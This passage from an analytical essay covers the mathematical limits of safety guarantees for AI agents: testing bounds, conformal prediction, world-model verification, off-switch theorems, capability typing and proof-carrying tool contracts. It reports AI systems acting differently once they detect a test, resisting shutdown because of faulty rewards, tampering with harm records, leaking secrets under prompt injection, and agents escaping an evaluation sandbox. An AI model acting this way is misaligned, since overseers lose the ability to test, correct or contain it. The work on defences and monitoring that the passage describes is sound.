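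One experiment simulated a system that answered difficult science questions and was weak in chemistry. An automatic auditor used each result to choose which questions to try next. It detected the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, which frequently passed the flawed system. An auditor given the weak group in advance needed only 15 to 25 questions. A second experiment used a language model that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time in individual categories. With a target of 83%, the automatic auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being given the categories.

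The fixed plans passed the flawed system, but those passes were valid because a pass describes only one auditor's search. It applies to the whole system only if the auditor would eventually find any failing group that exists. Even then, the claim doesn't cover a weakness that affects one request in a thousand, because it excludes groups smaller than 5% of requests.

With Ville's inequality, the number and choice of tests need not be fixed in advance. Singh (2026) notes in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that the tests need not be independent either. In the bet against a 1% failure rate, the claim need only be that each test has at least a 1% chance of failing, given all earlier results. The remaining premises are that the tests are scored correctly and that the system behaves the same way after testing as it did during it.

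### Margins of error from past cases

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around a new prediction. The shop can use that margin to judge how far to trust the agent's next answer, which it can't do from a failure rate. Suppose the agent estimates refund amounts, and the engineers have 99 past refunds that weren't used to train it. They sort the agent's errors on those refunds by size and find that the 90th smallest is €4. The next estimate will then be within €4 of the correct amount with probability at least 90%.

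The premise is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 refunds is equally likely. I.i.d. cases are always exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the newest error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The argument does not depend on how the agent works, but the 90% is an average over all refunds. In the earlier mixture of 90% simple and 10% hard refunds, the margin could be right for every simple refund and wrong for every hard one.

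Exchangeability fails if requests change over time. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the past refunds come from one distribution and the new one from another, the chance that the margin is too small rises by at most d. With d = 0.05, coverage is still at least 85%. Likewise, a failure bound of 0.1% rises to 5.1% at the same d, so d must be about as small as the bound for the test result to stay useful.

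Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, treat gradual change. They give each past case i a weight wᵢ, fixed in advance, and prove that the loss of coverage is at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole dataset and its distribution after the new case and case i swap places. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of those two cases.

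Suppose the distribution of refunds moves by 0.001 with each new refund. With equal weights on the last 1,000 refunds, the theorem allows coverage to fall from 90% to 23%. If each refund has 5% less weight than the one after it, coverage stays above 86%, but the margin is less precise because it depends mostly on a few dozen recent refunds. In records of Australian electricity use, Barber and colleagues found that ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. The shop needs a limit on d to get a guarantee from the formula, but it cannot measure d for refunds that have not arrived.

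### A harm budget for phone agents

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply a form of conformal prediction to agents that operate a phone. Before each tap or keystroke, a second model gives the proposed action a risk score. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a third model decides whether to stop, ask the user or make the agent reconsider. To set the threshold, Feng and colleagues take n labelled actions and find the highest value for which

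(harmful actions let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the user's harm budget. With 1,075 labelled actions and a budget of 5%, the threshold may let through 52 harmful ones. If the next action is exchangeable with these, it is both harmful and let through with probability at most 5%.

Feng and colleagues interpret the budget as a limit on the share of executed actions that are harmful, but the formula divides by all proposed actions. With a 5% budget, if the system blocks half of the proposed actions, up to 10% of those it executes could be harmful. The budget also applies to one action at a time. Over a run of 20 actions, the 5% budgets add up to 100%, which puts no limit on the chance that at least one action is harmful.

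Actions within a run are not exchangeable either, because each action changes the screen that the next one depends on. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that conformal prediction applied separately to each step gives no guarantee for a whole run. Feng and colleagues reduce the problem by splitting their data into blocks. They can also reweight past cases when some apps become more common, but reweighting does not help if an app update moves the button that confirms a payment.

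On 150 harmful tasks, CORA's harm rate was 4.37%, within a 5% budget. The theorem does not explain this result, because people wrote these tasks separately from the data that set the threshold. AutoGLM, a phone agent without the safeguard, had a slightly lower harm rate of 3.58%, but CORA handled 80% of the tasks correctly, compared with AutoGLM's 44%.

### When deployment departs from the test

If the mix of requests changes but the agent's failure rate on each type of request stays the same, engineers can bound the effect in advance. As long as no type becomes more than c times as common as it was in the test, the overall failure rate will be at most c times the rate measured in the test. For example, if hard refunds rise fivefold, from 10% to 50% of requests, a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5%.

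For a type of task that was not in the test, there is no such c. The agent might fail every task of that type and still have the same clean record. Kaur compared prompts from two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That is a reason not to apply the benchmark results to ordinary use. The prompts are meant to imitate attacks and may still resemble real ones, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

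A new version of the language model also has no bound until it is tested. Littlewood and Strigini considered a simpler change, the repair of one fault in a program. A bad repair can add a new fault, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in the repaired program was to run it for a long time without failure. An upgrade changes far more than a repair, so the shop has to restart its count of clean tests. Experience with earlier upgrades helps only a little. By another of their formulas, someone who began with no opinion and has seen n successes in n trials should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten harmless upgrades, the probability that the next one is harmless is about 92%.

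An adversary who chooses the inputs makes the average failure rate irrelevant, as do the customers who send more of the refund requests that confuse the agent. Testers can imitate such people, but Kaur warns that an expert who tries a hundred attacks, each based on the last, has completed one trial, not a hundred. One trial can still be strong evidence. If the expert's method would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed attempt divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. But this evidence only covers attackers like this expert, and estimating the 90% requires trying the method on systems known to be unsafe.

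Some adversaries can wait until the test is over. Singh proves that if an attacker behaves normally until certification and raises the failure rate from p to v afterwards, the expected number of additional failures in H unsupervised tasks is at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ),

where 1 − γ is the minimum probability that the evaluator certifies a system that nobody is attacking. A longer or stricter test doesn't lower this number if it still certifies such systems equally often.

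The language model itself may also behave differently once it recognises a test. In an experiment by Singh, a language model given an adversarial goal estimated a 0.07 probability that certification was over during the assessment and 0.74 afterwards, compared with 0.14 and 0.49 when the clues it received were random. Because the model was assigned that goal, the figures are evidence that a model can tell the two phases apart, but not that models usually exploit the difference. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, further tests of the same kind add little because, as Kaur argues, even thousands of clean answers are then evidence only about a single choice by the model.

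Continuing to test a system after release does change the premise. Singh kept running a bet of the kind described above while the system operated, and permanently withdrew the system's permission once the evidence against the system was strong enough. Against an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and could see its current value, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks. Part of this drop occurred because the system carried out fewer tasks after losing permission.

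## Guarantees relative to a world model

A bound from testing covers only requests like the ones in the test. To cover other situations, an engineer can describe mathematically how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions, and then prove that the agent stays safe in every situation the description allows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for AI systems that could do serious harm. It argues that tests cannot be enough for such systems, because testers may miss a dangerous input and because powerful AI will itself create situations nobody has seen before.

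### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and gives the probabilities of what happens next. The safety specification gives each policy (a rule for choosing actions) a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding harm. The verifier calculates this value or proves a bound on it.

A certificate for the refund agent might read: "In this world model, the probability of a duplicate payment in 500 transfers is at most 1%." Nobody has to understand the agent's neural network to obtain such a certificate, as long as the verifier can check what the agent does. But the certificate applies to the agent's behavior in the world model, not in the real world. Smith described this limit in 1985.

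Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, and to do so conservatively where feasible. A conservative world model allows for more than can really happen. For example, it can give a set of probability distributions for the next state instead of a single one, much like the uncertainty sets in control engineering. The verifier then has to prove that the specification holds for every distribution in the set. If the real distribution is in the set, the guarantee holds in reality, even if nobody knows which one it is.

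Suppose the payment service sometimes repeats a transfer and the engineer doesn't know how often. A conservative world model allows every transfer to go out once or twice. A gate that stops the agent at €2,500 a day then keeps the shop's real loss to at most €5,000 a day. On days without repeats, the shop can use only half of its €5,000 limit. And if the service sometimes sends a transfer three times, which the model doesn't allow, the shop can lose €7,500 in a day.

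Proofs have become much easier to produce, which helps the verifier. But Dantas and Nowroozi (2026) identify the specification as the bottleneck in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of work published up to May 2026. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Dantas and Nowroozi found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees that an agent's plan for a whole task is safe.

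### A small error at every step

Few world models will match reality exactly, and small errors accumulate over a run. The error of a single step is the total variation distance between the real and modelled distributions of the next state. Suppose this error is at most ε for every state and action.

The calculation uses a standard fact, which *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) states among its tools. One can link a random draw from the real distribution to a draw from the modelled one so that the two differ with probability at most ε. Now imagine the agent running in the real world and in the world model side by side. After one step, the two runs are identical with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as they are identical, the agent faces the same choice in both, so the next step also matches with probability at least 1 − ε. After H steps, the runs have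 never differed with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. Harm can occur in the real run alone only if the runs have differed, so

P(harm in reality) ≤ P(harm in the world model) + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 500, the added term is 39%. A certified risk of 1% then guarantees only that the real risk is at most about 40%. To keep the added term under 0.1%, ε has to be at most about two in a million.

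| Error per step (ε) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| 0.000002 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Dalrymple and colleagues give essentially the same formula in a footnote, as an example of how a guarantee can account for errors in the world model.

The real risk can be as high as the formula allows. Suppose the service sends every transfer exactly once in the world model, but in reality it repeats one in a thousand at random. Over 500 transfers, the modelled risk of a duplicate payment is zero and the real risk is 39%. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives a general example of this kind, so nobody can tighten the formula without adding an assumption.

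One such premise concerns the length of the run. If runs end at random, the same work shows that the error is at most ε times the expected number of steps. An agent that finishes with probability 5% at each step takes 20 steps on average, so with ε = 0.001 the error is at most 2%, even though a few runs are very long. The actual error is often far below the bound. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) explains that bounds of this type assume the largest possible error at all times and don't account for the fact that some runs have already ended and can no longer go wrong.

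An ε of two in a million is hard to establish. If the world model makes definite predictions, ε is the chance that the real result differs from the predicted one. By the rule of three, supporting this figure at 95% confidence would take 1.5 million steps without a discrepancy, and those steps would have to resemble the ones in deployment.

The error does not have to be this small everywhere. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that it is enough to add up the average error over the states and actions the agent reaches. This helps an agent that keeps to familiar tasks. But an agent that plans with the world model searches for actions with good predicted results, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that this search can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

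*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that learned to navigate a warehouse mostly in the main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut used by forklifts, but its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met them. Delgrange proposes that agents continuously measure the error of their world models, treat such routes as uncertified, and plan fewer steps ahead where the error is large. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange notes that current error estimates often assume the agent has already explored everything.

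### When conservative models and short horizons help

Errors don't accumulate with the €2,500 gate, however many transfers the agent makes, because its proof already allows for the worst case of every transfer. They would accumulate if the set instead contained every distribution within ε of the engineer's best guess. Under one distribution in that set, something goes wrong with probability ε at every step, so the verifier itself would calculate a risk of about 40%. The certificate would be true, but the risk would be too high to justify deploying the agent.

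A shorter horizon reduces the error of each certificate. Over ten steps, an ε of 0.001 adds 1%. But fifty of these periods in a row again add 39%, unless something corrects the errors in between. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring whether observations still match the world model and switching to a trusted backup system when they do not. The shop could stop its agent after every ten refunds, compare the agent's record with the bank statement and reverse any duplicates. That would work for payments, but not for leaked bank details, because a leak can't be reversed.

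Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, describes an arrangement in which the verifier has to check only about two steps ahead. It checks whether a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next moves of a capable but untrusted controller. If not, the backup takes over immediately. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the untrusted controller is safe in the long run, but the guarantee depends on short-term predictions and on a backup that works. Engineers may know how to build a backup for a power grid, but it isn't clear what one would do for an agent that negotiates contracts by email after a message has gone out.

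### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, attended the workshop where the Guaranteed Safe AI paper was developed, but rejects the paper's central claims. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that the framework has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

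Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately, and gave three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

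The second reply is the weakest. An AI system needs to predict the results of the plan it carries out, but a verifier has to rule out harm from every action the system might take, which can require much broader knowledge. People also can't inspect a world model inside a neural network, even a good one. The third reply is correct that a regulator or a competitor can challenge explicit assumptions, but the assumptions have to be small enough to check. A person can check "no transfer goes out more than twice" in an afternoon, but nobody could check a world model of everything a chatbot's users might do with its advice.

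Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that the physical and social world has no complete set of rules that a proof could use, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like one. Steve Omohundro, also a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies that physicists do have complete laws for everyday phenomena, in the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity. Engineers in each discipline have built on these laws to create simpler models and design rules that a safety proof can use. He adds that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones in ways that make proofs about them possible.

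The laws of physics do not settle the dispute, because no computer can derive the behaviour of a human body from them. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. Omohundro's point about design is stronger, but it applies only to the machine, not to everything the machine affects. An engineer can prove that a program has no buffer overflow, but to prove that its harmless-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, the engineer needs a world model that includes the server and the bug.

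The two sides have debated this using the example of DNA synthesis machines, which could produce a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds took an earlier proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to mean that the machine must prove each sequence safe for humans, which he said would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they meant only that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and engineers would prove that the machine cannot make anything else. Such a proof is feasible, but it takes as a premise the board's judgement that the listed sequences are safe.

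Ammann suggests putting some of the biology into a conservative world model. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so a verifier could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject any sequence that might allow entry. She acknowledges that this would also reject some useful gene therapies and that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

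In other respects the two sides are closer. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification, broadly supports using AI to write verified software and wants a portfolio of methods. He also thinks monitoring during operation is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This is too harsh on the defenders, because their guarantee is conditional and a monitor can detect when the condition has failed. Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Omohundro agrees that verifying the neural networks of today's large language models is probably impractical, and would instead verify a gatekeeper that checks their outputs. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can build conservative world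 models for physical systems that are true and still permit useful actions, and Hatfield-Dodds asks for a demonstration.

### Theorems that need the truth on the list

A world model can also consist of many rival theories, each with a probability that changes as data come in. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to bound the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory is true. Its guardrail keeps every theory that is still plausible enough, finds the highest probability of harm under any of them, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

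The proof resembles that of the auditor's bets. Let w be the true theory's prior probability, before any data arrive. As data arrive, 1 divided by the theory's current probability does not rise on average, and the chance that it ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory's probability never falls below w/20. If w is 1%, this floor is 0.05%. Suppose a guardrail keeps every theory whose current probability is above a threshold just below the floor. With at least 95% probability, the true theory is always among those kept, so the highest risk estimate among them is never lower than the real risk. This result does not require i.i.d. data.

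If w is zero, the argument fails, because no amount of data can raise a theory's probability from zero. Suppose the shop's engineers consider three theories, in which the payment service repeats 0.1%, 1% or 10% of transfers, regardless of amount. In fact, it repeats every transfer above €1,000 and no others. One refund in a thousand is that large, so the data fit the first theory well and its probability approaches 1. When the agent proposes a refund of €1,500, the guardrail estimates the risk of a duplicate at 0.1%. The real risk is 100%, far above even the highest of the three theories' rates, 10%.

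The engineers could add many more theories, but each one would then start with a lower probability, so the guardrail would have to take less plausible theories into account. In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. The experiment used 1,024 theories about the rewards, all equally probable at first, one of which was true. For 95% confidence, the guardrail would have to keep theories with a probability as low as 0.005%. As the researchers lowered this cut-off towards zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom caused an explosion but earned little. With a high cut-off, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions.

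This was a favourable case because the list was certain to include the true theory and the program could calculate every probability exactly. For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the probabilities with a neural network, and they list the network's errors as an open problem. They also ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the estimates.

Their analysis shows one way data can fail to identify the true theory even when it is among the candidates. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. Both fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records. With high probability, a low enough cut-off keeps both theories. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records count as evidence against the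 true theory.

### The off-switch theorem

A theorem about shutdown depends on the same premise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), studied a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, for an action of uncertain value U,

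average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0),

so the robot never gains by disabling its switch. The argument assumes that the human knows U and chooses rationally, that waiting costs nothing, and that the robot's uncertainty is well founded.

Now suppose a programming error has made the robot certain that the action is worth +10. When the human tries to switch it off, the robot cannot treat this as evidence that the action is bad, because it gives that possibility a probability of zero. It must conclude that the human is mistaken and that acting (worth 10) is better than obeying (worth 0).

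*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the error is in the robot's reward function, its formula for the value of an action. A safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky one is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In one robot out of ten, a wrong sign in the formula turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot expects the risky action to be worth at least 2, so it takes that action whatever the human advises and ignores the order to shut down. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative and the human would be better off without the robot. Carey notes that, with a trivial change to the example, a wrong prior causes the same problem.

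Carey then gave the robot an override that obeys the shutdown order whatever the robot believes. The human can now ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown, which yields 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will take a route on which it never receives the order if one is available. Carey also tried compensating the robot for being shut down. This worked if avoiding the button left the robot slightly worse off, but failed if it left the robot slightly better off.

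Carey mainly argues that the switch's guarantee should not depend on whether the designers got the whole prior and reward function right, because people need the switch most when the designers have made a mistake elsewhere. He prefers a guarantee that requires only one small, verified module to be correct.

Correct beliefs are not enough either if the human knows less than the robot. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

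| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a rational user says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So an assistant that has correct beliefs and shares the user's goals sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is rational. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less.

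Later theorems about the off switch also depend on their own models. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes in its example that the human and the robot know the same prior, and concedes that this is unlikely in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) counts a switch as working if an "off" command leads to an off state in the mathematical model. A switch with a broken wire can meet this definition if the model leaves out the wire.

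### ARIA changes course

The largest test of Guaranteed Safe AI was meant to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The first plan, from early 2024, had three parts: tools for writing world models and proofs, specialised AI systems that could use the tools, and applications in areas such as energy grids and supply chains. ARIA hoped that successful applications would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers that check its outputs against a specification.

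In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop the specialised AI systems, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen no applicant. The agency moved the £18 million for this work to the tools.

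The programme later also dropped a planned second call for applications that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, while letting existing projects finish. According to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer such AI than a general chat service, but the demonstration had less value once companies were offering such AI openly.

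Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, the second programme thesis, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and aims to make society more resilient instead. The toolkit is meant to let large numbers of AI agents write mathematical models and proofs in a common language, which should cover software, continuous physical processes and uncertainty where the probabilities are unknown. A leading candidate for the first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A 2026 funding call invited some teams to build and verify such components and others to attack them.

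ARIA has dropped the planned second round of physical applications, which could have shown whether world models are accurate enough, though none of the stated reasons is that they proved too inaccurate. It has begun instead with software, where even Hatfield-Dodds expects formal methods to be useful. Physical systems remain a later aim of the programme, which ends in 2027. The new thesis also treats choosing the premises as work for people. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so part of the toolkit is meant to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Another part addresses the simpler question of whether a proof that a regulator receives is about the system in front of them.

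## Guarantees that assume nothing about the agent's choices

Omohundro's gatekeeper checks the outputs of an unverified language model. An engineer building such a gatekeeper can treat the agent as a source of arbitrary requests and prove that the software between the agent and its tools handles every possible request safely. The proof then requires a mathematical model of the tools but not of the agent.

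### A proof for every possible request

Suppose the shop also wants no single refund to exceed €100. A gate like the one for the €5,000 daily limit can block every request above €100, so the rule holds whatever the agent requests.

The guarantee therefore needs no premises about probability. Let P(x) be the probability that the agent makes request x. The probability of a forbidden payment is the sum of P(x) over all requests for which the gate would make such a payment. There are no such requests, so the sum is zero for every P. The result holds even if the agent's errors are correlated or its behaviour drifts, and the shop can install a new language model without repeating the proof.

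A limit on one number is easy to enforce, but leaks are harder to prevent because each step may be harmless on its own. The agent may need to read a customer's bank details for one task and use the internet for another. A gate that checks each request separately allows both, so it cannot stop the agent from reading the details and then sending them out.

### Code whose compiler tracks access rights

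*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how to prevent such leaks with a programming language. The agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. A program can affect the outside world only through capabilities, which are values that grant access to, for example, a folder or a list of websites. The compiler works out which capabilities each piece of code could use and records them in the code's type. Code that uses none is pure, meaning it can only compute a result from its inputs.

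Suppose the shop keeps bank details in a wrapper called Classified. The wrapper accepts only pure functions from the agent, applies them to the details, and wraps the results again. A function that extracts the last four digits of an account number is allowed. If the function also writes the number to a file, it needs a capability for that file, so it has the wrong type and the compiler rejects the program.

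The agent never sees the details. If its program prints a wrapped value, the user sees the content but the agent receives only the text "Classified(\*\*\*\*)". When a task requires a language model, such as summarising a confidential complaint, the program can send the wrapped text to a second model that the shop trusts, and the answer comes back wrapped.

All this depends on programs being unable to forge capabilities or hide their use. Ordinary Scala has features that allow both, so agents have to write in a restricted "safe mode". Machine-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but there is not yet an argument that safe mode as a whole provides the intended guarantees.

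### Secrets under attack

Odersky and colleagues tested the design on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text an agent reads. They also added 11 tasks in which the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked any secrets in 131 trials. Without it, Claude leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11.

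On their own, 131 independent trials without a leak would support only a bound of about 2.3% on the leak rate, and only for similar attacks. The stronger claim that no program can leak a wrapped secret depends on the compiler and the type system. The experiment is more useful as evidence that agents can still work under these restrictions. With the wrapper, the two models completed 99% and 90% of ordinary tasks correctly despite the injections, compared with 83% and 88% without it.

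Writing typed programs did little harm to the agents' performance in other tests. On τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, three language models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with typed programs than with ordinary tool calls. On 300 software repairs, MiniMax solved 125 with typed programs and 130 without them.

The results were more mixed on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections. Odersky and colleagues say their agent completed a share of tasks comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while a program runs. But with OpenAI's o4-mini, their agent completed 53% of office tasks and CaMeL completed 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, their agent completed 64% of travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1.4%.

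Only one of 1,926 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. The attacker had placed a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews of the hotel the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the recommendation. Odersky and colleagues argue that this isn't a hole in the type system, because the rules allow public reviews to reach the user. They are right, but such a message could still mislead a user.

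The compiler also cannot determine whether a program's answer is correct. It does not prevent a program from revealing a secret through timing, for example by running longer if an account number is even. If the agent is allowed to start an external program, the types do not restrict what that program does.

### A proof with every call

The proof-carrying contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues can express any rule that the parties can state precisely. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and lets the agent disclose the passport only to the consulate.

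The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and runs the tools. Each tool has a model that lists the changes it might cause, including failures and partial results. When the agent requests a call, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove:

*For every state that fits what the agent can see and obeys the contract, and every state the tool's model allows during the call, the second state also obeys the contract.*

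The model must also allow at least one state. Otherwise a call that the model does not cover would pass the test vacuously.

Suppose the agent wants to book a hotel rated 8 for €900 and has spent nothing so far. During the call, the recorded spending is either €0 or €900, both within the budget, so the proof is easy. The agency would earn a commission from another hotel, but that hotel is rated 5, so no valid proof exists for booking it. If an email contains an instruction to send the passport to a stranger, no valid proof exists for that either. The Airlock does not have to detect the conflict of interest or the attack.

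A fixed limit of €600 per night would also protect the budget, but it would forbid a first night at €900 followed by two at €500, even though the three nights together cost only €1,900. With proofs for individual calls, the agent can choose any combination that stays within €2,000.

The guarantee for the whole contract follows by induction. Each call starts in a state that obeys the contract, and its proof shows that it passes only through such states. Between calls, the Airlock runs its own control routine, which can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. A proof supplied at the start covers this routine. Since prices and mailboxes can change while the agent prepares a call's proof, that proof must also cover every change the model allows during a stated number of runs of the routine.

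Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, but they do not establish how often agents can find the proofs in time or how much useful work the agents would get done.

### From correct records to a safe world

The contract restricts the Airlock's records, which can differ from what happened in the world. For example, a ledger can show €900 when a hotel has charged €950. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add two premises. Fidelity means that the records remain a valid description of the world throughout every operation. Adequacy means that the world is safe whenever records that obey the contract describe it. Together with the theorem about the records, these premises imply that the world is safe.

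They show how this works for payments. Before the Airlock sends a payment instruction, it reserves the amount in its ledger. The instruction sets a limit that the payment provider must not exceed. For each instruction,

amount charged ≤ provider's limit ≤ amount reserved.

Adding these up over all instructions gives

total charged ≤ total reserved ≤ budget.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose the budget is €2,000 and the Airlock records a payment only when a receipt arrives. The agent sends an instruction for €1,500, and the ledger still shows zero until the receipt arrives. A second instruction for €1,500 sent in that time would pass the check, and the provider could charge €3,000. If the Airlock reserves the first €1,500 in advance, it rejects the second instruction.

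The refund shop's problem with repeated transfers has a similar solution. Each instruction has its own identifier, and a retry after a timeout reuses it so that the provider treats both requests as the same payment. This works only if the provider does treat them that way, and the whole argument also assumes that the provider never charges more than the limit. No proof about the Airlock can establish either fact. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record the evidence for each remaining premise and who is responsible if it fails. This record makes a failure less likely only if the responsible party acts on it.

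### Isolation is a premise too

The argument also fails if the agent can act without going through the Airlock. If the agent has the card number and pays a merchant directly while the ledger stays the same, the ledger no longer describes the world, so fidelity fails. If the agent can edit the ledger, the records can change in ways the tool models do not include. An engineer could extend the models to cover everything the agent might do, but if that includes breaking the contract during any call, no call has a valid proof and the agent can do nothing.

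Ciliberto and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is isolated. In practice, the agent runs in a sandbox without access to the Airlock's files or passwords. It has no network connection, except to the company that runs its language model if the contract allows it. Agents left OpenAI's isolated evaluation environment in July 2026 even though, as Kang and Kim recount, the company had tested and validated it.

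If the language model runs on another company's computers, the permitted connection to it gives that company everything the agent reads, even though every tool call carries a proof. The parties have to decide whether to accept this. Odersky and colleagues avoid the problem for wrapped data, which the agent's own model never receives.

### The software and hardware underneath

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, set out the premises that remain when engineers prove a guarantee of this kind for an agent framework, the software that connects a language model to its tools:

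- **Every effect passes through the checked interface.** The theorem does not cover an agent that can reach files or the network in some other way.
- **The formal description matches the running software.** Their proof concerns a formal state machine, which leaves out timing and operations that run at the same time.
- **The layers below behave correctly.** Faults in the language runtime, the operating system or the hardware can defeat the guarantee. The proof of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, also excludes hardware faults.

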